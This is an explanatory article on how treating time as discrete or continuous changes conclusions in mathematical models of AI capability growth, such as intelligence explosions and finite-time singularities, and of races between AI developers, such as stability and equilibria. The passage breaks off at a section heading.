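# Discrete and continuous time in models of AI capability growth and developer races

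## Two ways of treating time, and what stability means

Researchers studying where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading build mathematical models of capability growth and competitive investment. Models of capability growth describe how quickly AI systems improve at the tasks people give them, especially once those systems help to build their own successors. Models of competitive investment describe how much rival developers spend to get ahead of each other, and how much care they take. Both kinds of model can treat time as discrete, passing in steps such as a year, a training run or a round of a game, or as continuous, with quantities changing at every instant. Often the choice doesn't affect the conclusions. But in some models it determines whether capability passes every finite level before a fixed date (a finite-time singularity), and in others whether the rivals' spending ever settles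 down.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from that appeal in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each of two firms picks a development speed between zero and one and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is its starting level plus its speed accumulated over time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, rises at a constant rate below one. Firms race when they develop at full speed, and pace when they keep the capability frontier advancing at the same rate as the threshold.

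*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) models a similar contest in rounds. In each round, a company chooses Safe, which moves it forward by 1, or Unsafe, which moves it forward by 1.5, and it can't change its choice until the next round. Most of this work is about whether such a race ends in safe or unsafe conduct, and "ends" needs a careful definition.

### Steps and rates

A difference equation gives the next value of a quantity from its present value, one step at a time: xₙ₊₁ = F(xₙ). A differential equation gives a quantity's rate of change at each instant: dx/dt = G(x).

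Converting a stepwise model into a continuous one requires recalculating the growth rate. *Discrete vs. continuous dynamics in biology* (Jiao and Waxman, 2024) gives the example of a population that grows by a factor of 11 every generation, so that each member adds 10 more. If a modeller uses that 10 as the rate in a differential equation, dx/dt = 10x, the population grows by a factor of about 22,000 in one generation. The correct rate is the natural logarithm of 11, about 2.4. With that rate, the continuous curve passes exactly through every value of the stepwise model, however large the jumps. A modeller can therefore use either treatment for growth at a constant percentage without losing accuracy.

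A rest point is a state that the model's rule leaves unchanged, so F(x) = x in discrete time and G(x) = 0 in continuous time. Textbooks mostly call it an equilibrium, which is awkward in this field because game theorists use that word for something else. A model can have several rest points, or none. Sayama (2015), in *Introduction to the Modeling and Analysis of Complex Systems*, defines a rest point's basin of attraction as the set of starting states from which the system eventually arrives there. From some other starting states, the system may diverge to infinity.

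*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives an AI example, modelling a race between attack and defence with two coupled equations. A boundary separates the states that lead to containment from those that lead to runaway, so two races with identical rules can end differently if they start on opposite sides of it. The key threshold is the ratio between the rate at which the defender can prevent attacks and the rate at which growing capability opens new routes to catastrophe.

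### The two tests

A rest point is dynamically stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. Chen (2021), in lecture notes from the University of Washington, distinguishes this from a weaker property, in which a system that starts near enough to the rest point stays near it but need not return. A pendulum without friction has only the weaker property, because after a small push it swings forever within a narrow arc. With friction, it eventually comes to rest.

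To test for stability, we approximate the rule near the rest point with a straight line (or, with several variables, a flat plane). A small disturbance then splits into components that grow or shrink independently, each at its own rate, called an eigenvalue. In continuous time, a component with eigenvalue μ changes in proportion to e^(μt). In a stepwise model, each step multiplies the component by μ, so after n steps it is μⁿ times its original size. Components that circle the rest point as they grow or shrink have complex eigenvalues.

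A rest point is stable in continuous time if every eigenvalue has a real part below zero, and in discrete time if every eigenvalue has an absolute value below one. Each boundary is the value at which a disturbance neither grows nor shrinks, which is zero for a rate and one for a multiplying factor. The same eigenvalue can therefore indicate stability in one case and instability in the other. An eigenvalue of −1.5 means rapid, smooth recovery in a differential equation, but in a difference equation it means that the disturbance jumps to the other side of the rest point and grows by half at every step.

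Both tests cover only small disturbances. Sayama warns that the method reveals little about a nonlinear system's global behavior. A rest point that passes the test may still have such a narrow basin of attraction that one large shock pushes the system out of it permanently.

### A developer that revises its spending only now and then

Let x be a developer's spending and x* the level at which it would settle, given what its rivals are doing. Suppose the developer adjusts all the time, at a speed in proportion to the gap:

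dx/dt = −a(x − x*)

Here a is the speed of adjustment, which is positive. The only eigenvalue is −a, which is negative, so any disturbance dies out. After time t, the gap has shrunk to e^(−at) of its initial size.

In the stepwise model, the developer can revise its choice only once every decision period, which has length h. At each decision it sets its rate of correction to a times the current gap, as before, and holds that rate until the next decision. Over the period, its spending moves by ah times the gap in the direction of x*, so the new gap is 1 − ah times the old one. The factor 1 − ah is the model's eigenvalue, and its absolute value is below one only when ah is below 2.

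The table below uses a = 1 per year and spending that starts 10 billion dollars above x*. The last column gives the factor for a developer that adjusts continuously while an outsider observes its spending every h years.

| h (years) | Factor 1 − ah | Gap at successive decisions | Factor e^(−ah), observation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 | 0.22 |
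| 2.5 | −1.5 | 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75 | 0.08 |

In the bottom row, the developer is 10 billion over and starts cutting spending at 10 billion a year. That rate would be sensible for a few months, but the developer keeps to it for two and a half years, cuts 25 billion, and ends up 15 billion short. It then raises spending at 15 billion a year for another two and a half years and ends up 22.5 billion over. At h = 1.5 it also overshoots, but by less each time, so the swings fade. At exactly h = 2 the swings would stay the same size forever.

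Krivine, Lesne and Treiner show in *From discrete to continuous dynamics and back* that the same threshold applies to any one-variable rule of this kind. A stable rest point becomes unstable once the step exceeds twice the system's characteristic time, which is 1/a in the spending example. They compare the unstable case to a heating system that takes longer to deliver heat than the room takes to change temperature. The corrections arrive out of phase, so the room swings between too hot and too cold.

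The example makes the debatable assumption that the developer uses the same adjustment rate a however long it must wait for its next decision. If it knew that it could not revise its budget for two and a half years, it would presumably correct more gently. At a rate of 0.37 per year instead of 1, it would land exactly where a continuously adjusting developer would be. The problem therefore comes from a mismatch between the length of the period and the strength of the response. Whether real developers have this mismatch is an empirical question.

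With two or more variables, the limit on the decision period can be much shorter, because disturbances may circle the rest point as well as shrink. If a disturbance shrinks at a rate of 0.1 a year without circling, the decision period can reach 20 years before the rest point becomes unstable. If it shrinks at the same rate but circles about once every six years, and all parties revise their choices together, the limit drops to 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. (For an eigenvalue with real part −c and imaginary part ω, the condition is h < 2c/(c² + ω²).) Races can easily produce such circling, since each side adjusts its spending in response to the other's.

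### Three meanings of "discrete time"

A discrete-time model may describe periodic observation, periodic decisions or a numerical approximation. Papers do not always make clear which. The difference matters because only periodic decisions and numerical approximation can make a stable process unstable.

Observing a continuous process only at intervals does not make it unstable. Rivals may react to each other daily while an analyst sees only annual budgets. Observing every h gives the factor e^(−ah) in the last column of the table, which lies between zero and one for any positive a and h. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that estimating continuous arms race equations from data first required converting them into discrete time and judging the time-scale and the number of lags. Sampling can still mislead, because a cycle that takes exactly one year is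 invisible in annual figures. Krivine and colleagues recall the engineers' rule that the interval between readings must be shorter than half the shortest period.

When a single quantity adjusts smoothly, its readings never alternate above and below its rest point. Jiao and Waxman find continuous descriptions for some processes that change sign at every step, but only by letting the quantity take complex values between steps, which amounts to adding a second variable. Regular alternation in data therefore suggests periodic decisions, a lag or an unmeasured variable, unless it is noise.

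When the steps represent decisions, the instability is real. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker and a defender who both invest in AI for cybersecurity, each moving its investment towards the best response to the other's. In continuous time, the pair converges from any starting point, provided that responses are bounded and the equilibrium is unique. When they move in steps, this result holds only if the steps are small enough to prevent overshooting. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) finds that a long enough delay causes similar instability in arms-race equations, even in continuous time.

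Numerical approximation uses the same arithmetic as the developer with a long decision period, but for a different purpose. A computer cannot follow a curve through every instant, so the simplest recipe, Euler's method, takes the rate at the start of each step and applies it for the whole step. In the system being simulated, the rate keeps changing during the step, so any instability caused by holding it fixed is an artifact of the calculation. Krivine and colleagues demonstrate this with logistic growth, in which a population rises towards a ceiling. In one of their cases the true solution settles smoothly, but the computed one oscillates without end when the step is above 0.95 and can become chaotic from about 1.22.

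Approximating a continuous-time model with discrete steps can change its stability, however small the steps are. *Introduction to population dynamics and resource exploitation* (2021) applies Euler's method to a standard predator-prey model and finds the rest point unstable at every positive step size. In the original equations, small cycles around that point neither grow nor fade. If they turn at one radian per unit of time, a step of 0.1 enlarges them by about half a per cent each time, so after 1,000 steps they are about 145 times larger.

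A modeller can detect this kind of error by rerunning the simulation with half the step size or a better method, which will make an artefact shrink or vanish. Rerunning the simulation can't establish the right length for a decision period, because that is a fact about developers that somebody has to measure.

### Stability, equilibrium and safety

Everything so far concerns where a system goes, given a rule for how the parties behave. According to Smith, Lewis Fry Richardson, the physicist whose equations for arms races are the best known, described them as an account of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Game theory assumes that people do stop to think. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The definition doesn't cover how the players got there or whether they would return after a disturbance.

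The payoffs in *Humans Are More Diverse* show an equilibrium with no motion in it at all. Within a single round, a company facing a Safe rival earns 2.4 from Unsafe and 1.0 from Safe. Facing an Unsafe rival it earns 2.0 from Unsafe and 0.6 from Safe. Unsafe pays more either way, so in one round taken alone the only Nash equilibrium is for both to be unsafe. (Over the whole race, Unsafe choices add to a company's risk of a setback, and the calculation changes.)

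Equilibrium and dynamic stability do not always occur together. In Bono's model, the rest point is a Nash equilibrium because each side is making its best response, yet players who move in large steps may never reach it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can be in equilibrium while capability and safety keep advancing. If both firms race and safety advances at a speed of 0.6, the gap between the capability frontier and the safety threshold grows by 0.4 per unit of time indefinitely. This is still an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low enough, because neither firm gains by slowing down.

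Neither property guarantees safety. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both Markov perfect equilibria, meaning equilibria in strategies that depend only on the current state and are optimal from every state. We therefore can't infer whether firms are racing or pacing just from knowing that they are in equilibrium. In Bono's model, when AI wears down defences quickly, the attacker and defender reliably converge on what he calls a "costly steady state", in which both spend heavily.

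Models of AI races usually express danger as a hazard λ, the probability of disaster per unit of time, given that none has yet happened. Suppose a race settles at a constant hazard of 2 per cent a year and returns there after every disturbance. The race is dynamically stable, but the probability that disaster has struck exceeds one half after 35 years.

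## Capability growth in continuous time and in steps

A developer that adjusts its spending has a level to settle at. In most models of AI progress, capability has no such level. It keeps growing, and the question is whether it grows steadily, accelerates, or has a finite-time singularity. Most modellers start from one differential equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is a measure of capability, k is the growth constant, and the growth exponent p determines how the speed of progress depends on current capability. If p = 0, capability grows linearly. If p is below 0, progress slows as capability rises. Between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential (p = 1/2 gives quadratic growth). At p = 1 growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time, and above 1 capability becomes infinite in a finite time (a finite-time singularity).

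To find its date, we collect the terms in A on one side, A^(−p) dA = k dt, and integrate from the starting level A₀:

(A₀^(1−p) − A^(1−p)) / (p − 1) = kt

When p is above 1, A^(1−p) shrinks towards zero as A grows. The left side can therefore never exceed A₀^(1−p)/(p − 1), and capability passes every finite level before

t* = 1 / ((p − 1) k A₀^(p−1))

The factor kA₀^(p−1) is the proportional growth rate at the start. If that rate is 100 per cent a year, the singularity comes after 1 year with p = 2, after 10 years with p = 1.1, and after 100 years with p = 1.01. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, or half as long when p = 2.

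Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite on such a date. Modellers usually assume that the equation will fail before then, just as exponential growth describes a population well only until it becomes crowded. The equation can still be useful if it fits capability over several orders of magnitude before it fails.

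### Where an exponent above 1 comes from

Economists usually derive p from semi-endogenous growth theory, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress by human researchers. Its central equation is

dA/dt = δE^σ A^(1−β)

E is the amount of research labour and δ its productivity. The exponent σ measures the gain from adding labour, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is positive, the exponent on A is below 1, and technology grows more slowly than an exponential when E stays constant. Jones argues that past growth was steady because better technology also supported a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

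AI can replace that slow channel with a fast one. Suppose that AI systems do research as well as people, and let A be their computational efficiency. The effective research workforce is then the available compute C multiplied by A, because twice the efficiency runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting E = CA into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^σ A^(1+σ−β)

With compute held constant, this is the power law again, with p = 1 + σ − β. The exponent is above 1 exactly when σ is larger than β, that is, when the gain from more labour outweighs the rate at which ideas get harder to find. For example, if σ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, p is 1.3. If β were 1 instead, p would be 0.8, and progress would be slower than exponential even if every researcher were automated.

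Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this argument from one research sector to a network of sectors, in which research and automation in one raise the productivity of research in others. They find a technological feedback loop across the research sectors and an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

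Reading A as efficiency avoids having to put a number on intelligence, but it changes what the model describes. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also use their research to make their successors more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard model lets quantity replace quality without limit, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper proposes a model in which feedback runs through both the share of research tasks that AI can perform and its output per unit of compute on those tasks. If the objection is right, a rise in efficiency alone adds less useful labour than E = CA implies, and the simple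 formula for p is too generous.

### Growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity

In a power law, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this is a special feature of power laws, by allowing the speed of progress to be any function of capability:

dA/dt = f(A)

A small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

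t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

Suppose capability A grows at the rate dA/dt = f(A), where f is always positive. If the integral of 1/f(A) from the current capability level to infinity is finite, there is a singularity, meaning that capability becomes infinite in finite time. If the integral is infinite, capability may still grow without limit, but it takes infinite time to do so. Growth faster than exponential requires only that the proportional growth rate, f(A)/A, rises above every fixed level.

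The function A log A meets only the weaker requirement. Its proportional growth rate, log A, rises without limit but too slowly to make the integral finite. The solution is the double exponential A(t) = A₀^(e^t), with time in units that make the constant 1. Starting from 2, capability reaches about 6.6 at t = 1, 168 at t = 2 and 1.1 million at t = 3, and it remains finite at every later date. From the same starting level, dA/dt = A² has its singularity at t = 0.5.

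The table gives a selection of the cases that Ord works out. Constants are omitted, and t* is the date of the singularity.

| Speed of progress f(A) | Capability over time | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| constant | t | No |
| √A | t² | No |
| A | e^t | No |
| A log A | e^(e^t) | No |
| A (log A)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | Yes |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | Yes |
| e^A | −log(t* − t) | Yes |

Infinitely many borderline cases lie between the fourth and fifth rows. Multiplying A log A by log log A gives triply exponential growth, a further factor of log log log A gives quadruply exponential growth, and so on. None of these cases produces a singularity, but raising the last factor in any of them to any power above 1 does.

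Ord suggests a plausible mechanism that leads to A log A. If A is the number of AI researchers, and researchers benefit a little from each other's work, each might contribute in proportion to the logarithm of A. Ord notes in a footnote that the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred the same form in 2003, for the same reason. Kurzweil found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But the range of functions between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, and a modest tendency for ideas to get harder to find would push a process out of it. The range is much wider when progress comes in steps.

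### Steps of fixed length

An AI system cannot improve its successor continuously, because training a model or designing a chip takes time. The generation time is how long one cycle of this feedback loop takes. Ord compares the loop to the howl that occurs when a microphone picks up sound from its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which is short enough for a continuous model to be adequate, whereas many of the loops in AI research take months or years.

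If every generation takes the same time, the model is a difference equation:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

This equation has no singularity for any choice of f. Only finitely many generations occur before any given date, and each adds a finite amount of capability, so capability on that date is finite.

If f(A) = A² and capability starts at A = 1, the continuous-time solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which has a singularity at t = 1. In the stepwise versions, capability increases at the end of each step by A² times the step length and stays constant in between.

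| Time | Continuous | Steps of 0.1 | Steps of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.80 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.29 | 1 |
| 1 | singularity | 6.13 | 2 |
| 1.5 | – | 16,250 | 2 |
| 2 | – | a number with 104 digits | 6 |
| 3 | – | larger still | 42 |
| 4 | – | larger still | 1,806 |

With steps of 0.1, the two models differ by 10% at t = 0.5 and by more than a factor of two at t = 0.9. Capability in the stepwise model stays finite but still grows quickly.

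The gap arises because the differential equation compounds improvements within a generation. An improvement made early in a generation helps with the rest of it, whereas in the difference equation it has no effect until the next generation. With p above 1, the benefit of compounding more often keeps growing, and a singularity requires infinitely many rounds of compounding before a fixed date.

No solution of dA/dt = A² passes through the stepwise values, though other continuous curves do. After the first few steps, each value is roughly the square of the last (6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442), so the logarithm of capability roughly doubles every step. The differential equation with that behaviour is dA/dt = 0.69 A log A, which falls in the narrow range where growth is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. Keeping the same f when moving from steps to continuous time therefore changes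 the process being modelled, as it does for the population that grows elevenfold each generation.

Solving dA/dt = A² by Euler's method gives exactly the figures in the table. The finite values after t = 1 are then an artefact of the numerical method, because the equation has no solution there. But if the steps represent real generations of AI systems, the singularity is an artefact of modelling growth as continuous.

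Whether any of this growth counts as an intelligence explosion depends on the definition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. By that definition, a system whose capability grows from 42 to 1,806 to more than three million in successive generations is not undergoing an intelligence explosion.

### Generation times that shrink

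Generations need not all take the same time, since a more capable AI system may build its successor faster. Ord therefore places the difference equation in calendar time. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth generation and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. His theorem is that capability has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … converges to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time;
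- the sum of the improvements ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, so capability is finite on that date. If the improvements have a finite sum, capability has a ceiling however many generations there are. If the times have a finite sum and the improvements add up to infinity, infinitely many generations finish before a fixed date and take capability past every level.

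Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Suppose that the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Capability then grows extremely fast, but the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, has no finite limit, so there is no singularity. Now suppose that the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. The gain per generation shrinks towards zero, yet this process has a singularity. In Ord's terms, a curve can become steeper because each step rises further or because each step takes less time, but only the second can make it vertical.

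Doubling time is therefore the wrong measure for this purpose. In the example with steps of 1, capability grew from 6 to 42 and then to 1,806. The doubling time was 0.36 in the first of these generations and 0.18 in the second, and it keeps falling towards zero even though every generation lasts the same length of time.

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, built a model in which each generation is shorter than the last. According to Ord, Solomonoff began with the regular doubling of computing speed. If AI supplied the labour behind each doubling, each doubling would also double the researchers' speed, so the next would take half as long. The first doubling takes 2 years, the second 1 year, the third 6 months, and the whole infinite series takes 4 years. This is the stepwise counterpart of dA/dt = kA² with a singularity at 4 years.

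The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the speed-up need not be exponential. The series still converges if the machines of the nth generation are n² times as fast as the first, but it diverges if they are only n times as fast. The exact threshold is the sequence n log n log log n …, the same pattern that separates singular from non-singular growth in the differential equation.

With a floor of one month on the doubling time, the first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would take 0.75 months without the floor, but it and every later doubling take one month. From month 46.5, growth is exponential, with one doubling per month.

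| Speed compared with the start | Months needed, no floor | Months needed, one-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| about 1,000 times | 47.95 | 51.5 |
| about 1 million times | just under 48 | 61.5 |
| about 1 billion times | just under 48 | 71.5 |

A floor of one day instead of one month would allow only five more accelerating doublings before it took effect.

Ord thinks a floor on the generation time is very likely, and he describes the path that would follow if each generation improved capability by a constant factor. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the generation time reaches its floor, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as capability approaches a ceiling, which may come from the hardware,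 the training data, the algorithms or the limits of intelligence itself. A power law with p above 1 could fit the acceleration well, but only while the generation time keeps falling.

### Retraining and other candidates for a floor

Retraining a model from scratch seems to set a minimum time between generations, because many improvements have no effect until someone trains a new model with them. If every training run took three months, there could be only four generations a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential if each generation brought a larger proportional gain than the last, but capability could not become infinite in finite time.

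AI systems might also shorten the training of their successors. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), conclude that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would make the feedback loop strong enough to accelerate. Ord reports that they also considered systems that each make their successor slightly quicker to train and run. If the first generation took three months and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many generations would take only 30 months. With a floor of two weeks, the first 18 generations would still take 25.5 months, and each later one would take two weeks. Eth and Davidson do not suggest that such improvements could go on indefinitely, and Ord expects training time to reach a limit that further effort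 cannot lower. Generations could therefore get shorter at first, but retraining would stop them from getting shorter once they reached that limit.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains why extra researchers might not lower such a limit. Some computations in training runs and experiments have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips can shorten each experiment. He gives the example of a robot factory. However many of today's engineers it hires, it will not double its productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because the engineers have to find, carry out and test improvements over several rounds.

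The standard growth models keep σ constant however large the workforce becomes, so enough researchers can produce any speed of progress. Trammell adds a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at one time, which rises as technology improves. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual result stands. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may increase the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Which case applies to AI research is an empirical question that Trammell thinks researchers have barely studied.

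The ceiling doesn't depend on dividing time into steps, so a modeller who rejects Ord's difference equations could still reach a similar result. But Trammell's argument sets a less firm limit than a fixed floor would, because better tools might let engineers rebuild the whole factory much faster. AI researchers may also be far easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share everything they produce.

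### Delays and random improvements

A delay can represent the length of the loop without dividing progress into steps. Ord lets the speed of progress today depend on capability a fixed lag L ago:

dA/dt = f(A(t − L))

This equation cannot produce a singularity either. For the next L units of time, the right side depends only on capability levels already reached, which are all finite, so capability is finite at the end of that interval. The same reasoning applies to every later interval. With f(A) = A², a lag of 1 and a capability of 1 up to time zero, the values at t = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 2, 4.3, 13.3 and about 78. As with steps, a singularity becomes possible if the lag shrinks towards zero fast enough.

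In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite Ord's discussion of the time between rounds and test the growth law with improvements that arrive at random moments. Each improvement multiplies capability A by some factor above 1, and the expected wait for the next one is proportional to 1/A^(p−1). They prove that a singularity is certain when p is above 1 and impossible otherwise, whatever the sizes of the improvements.

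Ord's theorem accounts for this result, in which a singularity still occurs even though progress comes in steps. When p is above 1, the expected wait shrinks with every improvement, and for improvements of equal size it shrinks by a constant factor, so the total expected wait is finite. The basic model has no minimum time between finding an improvement and using it. When Li and colleagues add a fixed deployment delay, the singularity disappears. In their deterministic version, the logarithm of capability is eventually multiplied by about σ/β each time the delay passes. With their illustrative values (σ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so p is 1.39), a three-month delay would multiply the logarithm by about 3.7 a year. This growth is doubly exponential, as in the fixed-step model.

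Li and colleagues' numerical example shows how easily a difference in calibration can be mistaken for a difference between discrete and continuous time. They set the initial pace so that capability would double in 4.5 months if the pace stayed constant. The differential equation then reaches its singularity after 16.65 months, while a model with random improvements that each double capability takes 19.00 months on average. The differential equation gets there sooner because its growth accelerates during the first doubling, which takes only 3.94 months. If the modeller instead sets the first doubling to 4.5 months in both models, the differential equation also gives 19.00 months. Randomness still produces a wide spread, with 90 per cent of the simulated worlds reaching the singularity between about 10 and 32 months. Li and colleagues stress that these figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

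### Overlapping loops

One weakness of the stepwise model is that progress in AI research doesn't all come from a single loop. Ord himself lists loops that take seconds, such as redesigning the software scaffold around a model, months, such as improving pretraining, and decades, such as developing a successor to today's chip-making machines. Because many of these loops run at once and start at different times, total capability might rise almost smoothly, and a differential equation might describe it better than discrete steps would.

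Smooth growth does not by itself restore the singularity. Babies are born every second and the human population grows smoothly, but each baby needs many years to become a parent. Similarly, if every loop in AI research has some minimum length, an improvement cannot contribute to further progress until at least the length of the shortest loop has passed. The argument for delay equations then applies with L set to that length.

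A shortest loop of a few seconds would restrict growth very little. A process that compounds every few seconds would in practice follow the continuous model until it reached some other limit. The disagreement is about whether short loops can sustain growth by themselves. Ord thinks they would quickly run out of improvements. In his view, an unchanging model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may gain something, but further gains eventually require a better model, and the longer loop then sets the pace. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about how AI research works and does not follow from the theorem. If most of the gains came from changes that need no new training run, the relevant generation time would be much shorter than the time between major models.

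### Whether the difference matters in practice

The theorem is about infinite capability, which nobody needs to plan for. In Solomonoff's model, a one-month floor makes no difference until capability has grown 32-fold, so it has no effect if capability has a ceiling at thirty times its starting level. The floor delays a thousandfold gain by three and a half months, in a process that takes about four years.

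How soon a floor on the time per generation of AI systems takes effect matters more than whether there is one. Li and colleagues reconstruct a calculation by Chan and colleagues in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 0.76 times as long as the last. Nine doublings, a gain of about 500 times, then take about 17 months. If each generation doubles capability, a one-month floor raises the total to about 18 months, and the continuous model is a good approximation. A three-month floor raises it to about 29 months, because the floor applies from the third doubling.

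So for gains of this size, a continuous model can be off by a month or a year, depending on a quantity it omits. Progress is not slow in either version. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of human-only progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers.

### What a finite stretch of data can establish

Suppose an observer measures capability carefully for some years and finds that progress speeds up more than in proportion to capability. In the power-law model, this means that p is above 1 and a singularity follows. Ord shows that without the power law, the same finding establishes very little about whether there will be a singularity. The integral condition depends on f at every level of capability up to infinity, and slow growth over one range can be outweighed by fast growth over another. The condition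 on generation times likewise depends on the whole infinite series. Ord still counts such measurements as limited evidence.

His example is a capability measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is faster than exponential growth but finite at every date, although someone who knew only the power law would conclude that a singularity was coming.

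The problem is just as severe for generation times. Compare a loop whose nth round takes 1/n years with one whose nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years. After a million rounds, the first has taken 14.4 years and the second 13.5. The second will complete infinitely many rounds within 100.6 years, while the first never will. No realistic measurement of the first few dozen rounds could distinguish them.

Whether capability growth is faster than exponential depends on how capability is measured, because exponential growth in one measure is linear growth in its logarithm. Switching between a measure and its logarithm does not change whether there is a singularity, because if either passes every finite level by a certain date, so does the other.

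Other pairs of measures can also differ in whether they become infinite. A system that stops making mistakes on a set of tasks has an infinite average time between failures, but a finite success rate of 100 per cent. Ord applies this to the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50 per cent success rate. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark, but the system might still lack abilities that the benchmark does not test. The time horizon is also a duration, not a speed, so an infinite value would not by itself shorten the generation time.

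Ord suggests measuring the generation time directly and perhaps requiring AI companies to report it, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it. These figures could show whether each round of the loop is shorter than the last, and by how much, though they could not prove that a singularity will or won't happen.

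## How compounding growth changes the gap between developers

Let A be the leading developer's capability and B the follower's, and suppose both grow by the same law, dA/dt = kA^p and dB/dt = kB^p. An analyst can measure the lead as a difference (A − B), a ratio (A/B), or a time lag, which is the time since the leader had the follower's current capability. The lead can grow by one of these measures while shrinking by another.

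Under this law, growth depends only on present capability. Once the follower reaches a level the leader has already passed, it repeats the leader's path from there. A follower three months behind therefore stays three months behind, whatever the value of p.

The ratio does depend on p. It changes at a proportional rate equal to the leader's growth rate minus the follower's:

k(A^(p−1) − B^(p−1))

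When p is below 1, the ratio A/B shrinks towards 1. At p = 1 it stays constant, and above 1 it grows. The difference A − B grows for every p above 0. So when p is between 0 and 1, the leader can seem to pull away on a chart with a linear vertical axis while the follower is closing the gap in percentage terms.

The table uses k = 1 and starting capabilities of 1.1 and 1.0.

| p | Time lag | Ratio at t = 0 | Ratio at t = 0.5 | Ratio at t = 0.9 | Difference at t = 0.9 |
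|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.098 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 11.0 | 100 |

With p = 2, the leader reaches its singularity at about t = 0.91 and the follower at t = 1. When the leader's capability becomes infinite, the follower's is only 11, although the time lag between them is the same as at the start.

In unit steps, the follower goes through the same values as before (1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806), while the leader goes through 1.1, 2.31, 7.65, 66.1 and 4,437. The leader's ratio to the follower rises from 1.10 to 1.16, 1.27, 1.57 and 2.46. It keeps growing but never becomes infinite, because generations of fixed length rule out a singularity. The lag settles at about a sixth of a generation. A developer that starts a full generation ahead, at 2 against 1, has much larger ratios of 2, 3, 7, 43 and 1,807.

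Another advantage of the lag is that it doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability. Ord points out that Elo scores, the usual ratings for chess players, are the logarithm of an underlying strength that gives the odds of winning. If one chess program stays 1.1 times as strong as another, it stays about 17 Elo points ahead, and the ratio of their Elo scores shrinks towards 1 as both keep improving. The lag between them is the same whichever of these measures is used.

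A constant lag requires both developers to have the same growth rate k. If a lead brings in revenue that buys more computing power, the leader's k will be larger and the lag will grow too.

### When the follower can copy

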